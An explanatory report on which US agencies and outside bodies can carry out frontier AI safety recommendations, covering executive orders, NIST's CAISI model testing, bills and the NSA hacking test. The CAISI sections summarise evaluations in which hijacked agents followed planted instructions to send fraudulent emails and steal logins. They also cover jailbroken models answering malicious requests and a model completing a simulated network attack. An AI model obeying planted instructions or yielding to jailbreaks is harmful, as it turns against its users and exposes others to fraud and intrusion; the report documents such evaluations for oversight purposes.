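# Which US agencies and outside bodies can carry out frontier AI safety recommendations

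## What safety recommendations ask for, and what each agency has the power to do

Frontier AI safety recommendations are proposals for reducing the dangers that the most capable AI systems pose. Researchers, think tanks, companies and official commissions write them, often addressing them to "the government" of the United States. The government consists of departments, agencies and White House offices, most of which Congress created for purposes unrelated to AI. What happens to a proposal to make companies test their models before release depends a good deal on which office receives it. It might go to a measurement institute that knows how to test models but cannot order anyone to take part, or to an export-control office that can issue orders but has a different mission.

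A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about biology, including questions its developer didn't anticipate.

Safety became a government matter because the skills of frontier AI models affect people who have no dealings with the developer. A model that finds software flaws helps both the engineers who repair a hospital's systems and anyone who wants to break into them. President Trump acted on this concern on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which deals mainly with AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members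 of Congress, compares the order's treatment of advanced models to the treatment of sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses. It also describes a shift in federal policy since President Biden's order of October 2023, from safety (aligning AI with human values, for instance) towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Recommendations about safety in this sense now have fewer obvious recipients in the federal government than recommendations about security.

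### Seven kinds of request

The most useful way to sort recommendations is by the act they require. Each kind below has an example from 2026.

- Test models: Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified test of AI models' hacking ability.
- Write standards and guidance: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and "SI" is the administration's new term for AI.
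- Share reports of incidents and weaknesses: the Treasury has orders to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
- Protect systems and secrets: National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June, tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centres.
- Fund research: the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for work that scientists propose, presents itself in NSF's *Super Intelligence* as a major federal funder of AI research.
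- Set conditions on purchases: under the same presidential memorandum, national security agencies must ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.
- Check compliance: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by six companies, calls for an independent outside auditor.

These actions require very different amounts of power. NIST can publish guidance without any company's permission, and the NSF can fund a laboratory if Congress has given it the money. Testing an unreleased model is harder because someone has to persuade or compel the developer to share it. Compliance checks should come last, since an auditor needs a rule or a promise to check against.

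### Where an agency's power comes from

The government's power over a private company normally comes from an act of Congress. In the clearest recent example, Anthropic announced on 12 June 2026 that it was disabling two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the most likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

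Commerce had regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but applying the power to the mere use of an AI model was new. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law covers this. Even if it does, export-control law is poorly suited to making a developer run safety tests or report accidents, because Congress wrote it to govern who receives a technology. Just Security pointed out that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have little to use except private, one-off directives.

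An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to the executive branch. It has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or from Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). In the leading case, from 1952, President Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it.

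Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case set out the test courts still use. A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. When Congress has been silent, the president's authority is uncertain. A president who demanded licences for new AI models on his own authority would probably start in that uncertain category. Trump did not demand them, and Executive Order 14409 bars reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing.

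An executive order can set an agency's priorities without expanding its legal powers. For example, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks, and the Department of Homeland Security already had the power to issue binding operational directives through it, which civilian federal agencies must follow. Executive Order 14409 added a 30-day deadline for using that power but gave CISA no new authority over AI companies.

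A deadline in a presidential order still has some value, because an agency that wants a policy across the whole executive branch often cannot bind other agencies itself. Richards cited this as one reason officials ask a president for an order. But a later president can revoke an order, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office. A little over 16 months later, Trump included some similar tasks in his own order.

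Executive officials also need an appropriation, which is a grant of spending authority from Congress, before they can spend federal money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains. The same case law supports the rule that officials may not withhold money Congress has required them to spend. Executive Order 14409 includes the standard phrase "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Treasury had to set up its clearinghouse within 30 days, yet the Congressional Research Service found that the department did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget. An agency in that position has to take people and funds from other work, where the law allows it, or do the job badly.

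The government can also influence companies through contracts. A department can refuse to buy a model unless the seller agrees to a test or a security requirement, which then binds the seller. A company can avoid these terms by declining the sale. The Defense Department can also designate a company a supply chain risk, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026. That label can shut a company out of defence work, but it does not determine whether the company may release a model to everybody else.

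Most current federal work with frontier developers happens under voluntary agreements. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other chosen partners receive it, or may decline to do so. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers don't participate or if the review period is too short to find the risks.

A public promise can acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns signatories of the Accord that breaking their commitments could lead to claims of unfair or deceptive practices. A public company could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if the breach amounted to misleading investors. These risks give companies a reason to keep their commitments, but they don't give any agency the power to make a company commit in the first place.

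### "Shall", "in consultation with" and "in coordination with"

Official assignments often name half a dozen bodies, and the wording shows each one's role. Under Executive Order 14409, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall" release directives "through" the director of CISA and "in consultation with" the White House budget office and others. "Shall" creates the duty, which makes Homeland Security the lead agency, answerable if the directives are late. "Through" means that CISA does the work on its behalf, and "in consultation with" gives the budget office a right to offer its opinion.

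"In coordination with" suggests closer involvement, in which the agencies fit their actions together so that they do not duplicate or obstruct each other. The order defines neither phrase, and neither gives an agency a veto. Drafters who want to give one usually write "with the concurrence of". Congress treats the words as distinct, at least in places. A coastal management section of the United States Code, *Coordination and cooperation*, requires the responsible Secretary to "consult with, cooperate with, and, to the maximum extent practicable, coordinate" with other agencies. Only the duty to coordinate is limited to what is practicable, presumably because it is the most demanding.

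Consultation can be optional. The legal scholars Freeman and Rossi (2012) treated discretionary and mandatory consultation separately in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. The CISA assignment is mandatory, since the order names the officials whom Homeland Security must consult. Consultation is discretionary in a later order on the government's use of the term "super intelligence", which requires the President's science adviser to consult whichever agency heads he "deems appropriate".

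Responsibility is hardest to follow when the order assigns a task to several agencies. It assigns both the classified test and the voluntary scheme for disclosing models to the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks puts the lead agency first, and it shows the National Security Agency (NSA) leading the test and the Treasury leading the scheme. That is a sensible reading, but the order does not divide the work as clearly. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so an outsider cannot sue under it to get the work done.

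Putting one agency in charge of AI safety would be the sort of merger that Freeman and Rossi doubted could solve the problem of overlapping duties. Lawmakers have lasting reasons for giving such duties to several agencies, and they keep doing so. Freeman and Rossi preferred tools such as formal agreements between agencies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, has made similar recommendations. In August 2026, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science signed one such agreement, a memorandum on using AI in research.

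### Who can compel a developer

The table covers the federal bodies that most often receive safety recommendations. The last column shows each body's powers over private AI developers, which are narrower than its powers over other agencies, its own contractors or the people it funds.

| Body | Parent body | Legal basis | Relevant expertise | Power to compel a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
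| NIST | Commerce Department | NIST's founding act of 1901 and later amendments; National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 | Measurement, model testing, technical standards | None of its own; elsewhere in Commerce, officials can require export licences |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Homeland Security Act of 2002 and its 2018 amendment; federal information security law | Defence of civilian networks, software flaws | No general power over developers; its directives bind civilian federal agencies |
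| Defense Department, with the NSA | The department answers to the President; the NSA is part of it | National Security Act of 1947; National Security Agency Act of 1959 | Hacking, codebreaking, secret intelligence | Contract terms; priority for defence orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Energy Department, with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and national laboratories | The department answers to the President; the NNSA is part of it | Atomic Energy Act of 1954; Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977; NNSA Act of 1999 | Nuclear weapons, supercomputing | Controls on secret nuclear weapons data; no general power over models |
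| Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Answers to the President | Public Health Service Act of 1944; food and drug law | Biology, disease, laboratory safety | Limited mainly to medical products, through the Food and Drug Administration |
| NSF | Independent agency | National Science Foundation Act of 1950 | Selecting and funding research | None, apart from conditions on grants |
| Treasury | Answers to the President | Founding act of 1789; sanctions and foreign-investment laws | Banks and financial infrastructure | Sanctions and reviews of foreign investment; no general power over testing or release |
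| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Independent commission | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Consumer protection, competition | Demands for documents; action against unfair or deceptive practices |
| White House offices for science, cyber policy, budget and national security | Executive Office of the President | Separate statutes and presidential directives | Policy, budgets, settling disputes between agencies | None directly; they steer the agencies |

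The bodies that know most about dangerous capabilities have little power to make a developer cooperate. The FTC, which has the broadest investigative power in the table, is a consumer protection and competition agency with no classified knowledge of nuclear weapons or hacking.

The Defense Production Act allows the President to give defence contracts priority and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Richards gave the example of April 2020, when Trump invoked it to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. But those provisions concern supply, and Congress limited how they can be used to control the civilian market. As of July 2026, a general duty to submit frontier models for testing existed only in proposed legislation.

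### Bodies outside the government

Much of the expertise is outside the civil service. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run institution that works mainly for a sponsoring agency. It gives the agency long-term access to specialists whom the agency might struggle to hire on government pay. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation operates several FFRDCs. It is also NIST's partner in two AI centers, one of which is developing AI agents to detect and repair cyberthreats.

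In this report, a national laboratory is one of the Energy Department's 17 large research institutions, such as Los Alamos. Sixteen of them are FFRDCs run by contractors. The laboratories' scale makes them attractive for work unrelated to nuclear weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes an order requiring the Energy Secretary to combine the laboratories' data, computing and scientific expertise into one system.

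Universities do research and train people whom other organizations want to hire. Standards bodies such as ISO and IEEE bring companies and experts together to agree on technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Independent evaluators test models or inspect a developer's safeguards, usually with the developer's permission. Philanthropic funders can pay for work without waiting for Congress, but their funding does not give access to classified information or unreleased models.

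A civil-society body is an organisation, usually a nonprofit, that is independent of government and industry and does research, campaigns or monitors those in power. Only some evaluators and funders fit this description. None of these outside bodies can compel a developer by itself. They depend on a contract, an invitation or the backing of an agency with legal power.

### The new names

Official documents use several names for NIST's unit for testing frontier models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the unit, then called the AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit's page under the new name still carries news of a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model.

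The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, when Trump approved that as a secondary name in Executive Order 14347. Its statutory name is still the Department of Defense, and the "Secretary of War" in recent orders is the Secretary of Defense.

The widest change came on 29 September 2026, when Executive Order 14434 (The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026) required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the full text and attributes the change to a wish to improve public opinion of the technology. Agencies need not alter existing regulations, contracts, grants or earlier presidential orders, so both sets of terms will be in use for years.

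In federal documents, the new term "Super Intelligence" (SI) has the meaning that Congress gave "artificial intelligence" in 2020, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition probably covers an ordinary spam filter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that this conflicts with how researchers use "superintelligence", which is for a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Trump, but only Congress can put one into statute, as Arnold & Porter noted.

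The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), its programmes and partnerships continue, and the Marine Corps has told its personnel that the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stay the same under the new wording. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the institute's old topic page on AI with a new title, so its date can mislead. A search for federal work on AI safety now has to include both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence".

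## NIST: testing models before release by agreement with developers

CAISI, the NIST unit that tests frontier models, has had three names since 2023, but its method has changed much less. It asks for access to a model, and the developer may refuse. A recommendation that the government test models before release would naturally go to CAISI, because it is the main federal body that already does so.

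### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the unit in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to lead federal work on safe and trustworthy AI. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Trump administration kept the unit but dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. Officials presented the change as a turn towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

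Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish the unit in law, said in January 2026 that it had kept many of the same functions under both presidents. Its stated goals did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which included the word "safety". Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking the competition with China, and two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

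America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 AI policy programme, also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. This helps explain why CAISI's most detailed recent reports are about Chinese models, even though its agreements are with American companies.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives, and is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI.

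White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times that relied on unnamed sources. The same sources said CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

### How a test runs

Companies usually sell models with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators want these versions because a refusal hides what the model can do. A model that declines to write an attack program may be unable to write one, or it may be able to but trained to decline, in which case someone who gets round the refusal could use that ability. The results describe a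 more dangerous system than the one the public will use, so evaluators also have to test how well the safeguards hold.

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. When the AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024, its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health. Government evaluators may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The arrangement makes sense because CAISI's staff know how to measure a model, while a weapons specialist can better judge whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon.

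The May agreements provide for testing in classified settings, because some test questions or their correct answers are secret and so can't be used on an ordinary network. NIST has not described any of those tests in public. The classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is a separate project led by the NSA.

The published evaluations show roughly what the routine work involves. Evaluators give the model a fixed list of tasks, with software tools where a task needs them. They also cap the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it can use on each task. Without a cap, comparisons between models would be unfair, because a model with a larger allowance can try more approaches.

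The developer receives the findings and may change the model in response, and the agencies involved learn what the model can do. The public usually hears nothing about an unreleased model. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the models or explain what counts as one evaluation, so the total is evidence of little more than a working relationship with developers.

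A bad result has no automatic consequence. The May announcement mentions no pass mark and no power to delay a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The developer can repair the model, postpone it or release it as it is. Other officials who want to act on the findings must use their own powers.

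The government's June order that Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a CAISI test may carry little weight. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following week, but the pressure on Commerce to help reopen access came from Bessent and Wiles.

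Transformer also compared CAISI with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does similar work. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may suggest that CAISI found fewer weaknesses, but it may also have confidentially reported some that the companies did not publish.

A smaller agreement could make CAISI's results matter more to companies that want to sell to federal agencies. NIST says that CAISI will support evaluations of AI that agencies obtain through a shared platform called USAi, under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government.

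### Evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is the clearest public example of CAISI's methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model with open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and CAISI needed no agreement with the company to test it. CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware in April 2026 and published its findings on 1 May.

The evaluators used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They committed to the overall set in advance so that they could not pick benchmarks that gave the answer they wanted. Two benchmarks used unpublished tasks, to prevent models from seeing the answers in training. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that a faulty installation would not cause a poor result.

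| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
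| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To get the combined score, CAISI borrowed a technique from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model *i* has an ability θᵢ, a task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

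where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which works out at about 14 times lower odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

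CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, an OpenAI model then eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. In the table, DeepSeek V4 nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the well-known science and software benchmarks and beats it in mathematics, but falls well behind on hacking and on the two benchmarks with non-public tasks. This pattern suggests that the estimates differ because either DeepSeek V4 was trained on some public test material or DeepSeek chose tests that favored it, but CAISI's results don't show which. The eight-month figure would also change if CAISI weighted the fields differently, and the hacking score is an estimate from only part of the challenge set.

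CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare them. This matters for judging CAISI's independence, because the result favours a Chinese product even though the political message around its reports has favoured American AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates".

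The September 2025 evaluation also tested security. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some built with universities and other agencies. One experiment tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those using frontier American models to follow the malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole login details. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when they were phrased using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

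CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was narrower and much faster. CAISI and UK AISI published it on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's target date for publishing the weights. They concentrated on hacking and switched off the American models' safeguards, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

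The first test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each one into an exploit, or working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

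In the second test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes took this to mean that it could attack a small, poorly defended business network by itself, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its designers had built in a path to the end.

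Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. The comparison is rough because the estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on one benchmark. The single complete attack may be the most useful finding for anyone defending a network. Moonshot was about to publish the weights, and NIST warned in CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

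### A second testing programme inside NIST

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, and the launch documents describe no role for CAISI. Participation is voluntary, as it is in CAISI's tests, but the platform has a different purpose.

An organisation submits an original dataset and a task, and NIST keeps both in a sealed environment. Companies and researchers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data and scores the same way. Because developers never see the data, they can't train on it. The data's owner learns how well leading models handle a problem it cares about, and developers learn how their models compare with their rivals'.

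The first three tasks involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST had results from only one model at launch. The road map from NIST (2026) sets out four phases, eventually reaching hundreds of tasks, but the timing depends on capacity and on how many people take part. NIST also plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty in its score.

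Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis". This overstates the programme's focus on safety, since its first tests measure how well models read images. It could become useful for safety if an agency contributed a suitable dataset, and NIST wants the platform to hold sensitive government data eventually. But the plans do not include classified material, so the most dangerous weapons questions would have to be tested elsewhere.

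### Money, leadership and the halt to public reports

CAISI has a small budget for the breadth of its work. Congress provides about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer put the 2026 total at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The British institute had almost six times that total and more than three times CAISI's staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

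CAISI has had leadership turnover as well as money problems, and developers who lend it unreleased models have dealt with three heads in well under a year. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials connected his removal to the administration's dispute with that company. Chris Fall replaced him and was director when CAISI announced the May agreements. Fall resigned after a few months, the Associated Press reported, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

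In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times reported that some in the administration resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross and Bessent wanted security officials to have more say in evaluations. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow new products.

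The halt was partial, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July. But by August members of Congress were asking about the missing reports, and in November Associated Press still described the unit as having stopped publishing. Secrecy is reasonable for some findings, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a hospital network would help attackers. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model if they know the results will stay private. But outside researchers can't check methods and results they never see, and a company choosing between models isn't warned if one is easy to hijack.

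### Closer to the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that it did not identify. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI but pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that the President had commissioned from his technology advisers.

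Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise technical judgements, and that staff might soften or bury findings that embarrass a favoured company, or exaggerate findings about one that is out of favour. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a wider trend towards treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive branch to decide in secret. He argued that this approach leaves out risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public.

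Others told the Associated Press that a closer connection to the President could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The Anthropic episode supports the claim about prominence. People with access to the President settled the matter while CAISI's director held technical meetings, so a tester with the same access might have had more influence. Britain's experience is also somewhat encouraging, because UK AISI still publishes its work and finds weaknesses in the models it tests even though its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

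CAISI's position inside NIST had given it little protection. The White House had already removed one director and stopped most of the unit's reports before anyone asked staff to answer to the White House. The informal arrangement also makes it less clear who is responsible. If someone changes a finding before it is published, Congress will struggle to find out who did it, because the official chain of command still runs through NIST and the Commerce Department.

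The promise of more money is weaker, because a White House office can put a larger request in the President's budget but only Congress can grant it, and the November report mentioned no new funds. Critics worry about CAISI's independence, which would be easier to defend if CAISI published regularly, because outsiders would notice a change in what it reported.

### Bills to put CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI or lists its duties, so a future Commerce Secretary could reorganise or close it without Congress having to repeal a law. The House Science Committee tried to change this in the previous Congress by approving a bill for a center to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems (Tech Policy Press, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*), but the bill did not become law.

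In January 2026, Obernolte called for Congress to make CAISI permanent, arguing that it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency for the same work. The President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it should be permanent, though MeriTalk reported that he wanted it to concentrate on standards. That focus might lead CAISI to do less testing.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop, it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, about ten times CAISI's regular budget. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would also license the private auditors that large frontier developers would have to hire. The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*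 (2026). Transformer judged that most Democrats' objections to this override had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

Obernolte then moved the least controversial part into a separate bill. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would add the center to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 a week after its introduction.

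Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that committee members put off a larger change to funding, though Babin called adequate funding important in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. A House rule stopped them from exceeding $20 million, and Transformer reported that the bill's text now reaches that limit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected this to let CAISI do slightly more of its present work and do it slightly better. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, since Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety.

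The bill has committee approval but still needs the votes of the full House and the Senate, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. It would make CAISI permanent but would not make its tests compulsory, so developers could still refuse them.

A rival bill would make testing compulsory but give the job to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that Commerce would write the rules and the NSA would review covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations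 before releasing the model, unless the government missed its deadline.

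## The Defense Department and the NSA: a classified test of hacking ability

The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would make compulsory a job the NSA already does on a voluntary basis. The NSA is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to need early government attention. The department also used its influence as a large customer in 2026 to try to make a developer drop limits on the use of its model.

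### What Section 3 requires

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days from 2 June to build a classified test and design a voluntary framework for developers. The text in the Federal Register names three leaders for this work and three officials they must consult, but leaves the most important decision to one person.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the test and the framework | Treasury; Defense, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST |
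| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director; science adviser; director of CISA; other Defense officials "as appropriate" |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and "the Federal Government" together | Nobody named |

CISA helps lead the design but only advises on the determination. The Treasury and NIST have no named role in the determination, despite CAISI's experience.

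The test in clause (a) measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen would fall outside it. The agencies must set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a covered frontier model. The clause gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director without making clear whether that means setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, which is probably right, since somebody has to judge each model and the order names nobody else.

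Under the framework described in clause (b), a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model before general release. A bank or an electricity company with early access could use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

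The 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", not immediately before public release, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access. Thirty days is the maximum, so a review could take just a weekend. The clause does not cover what happens if the government finds something alarming.

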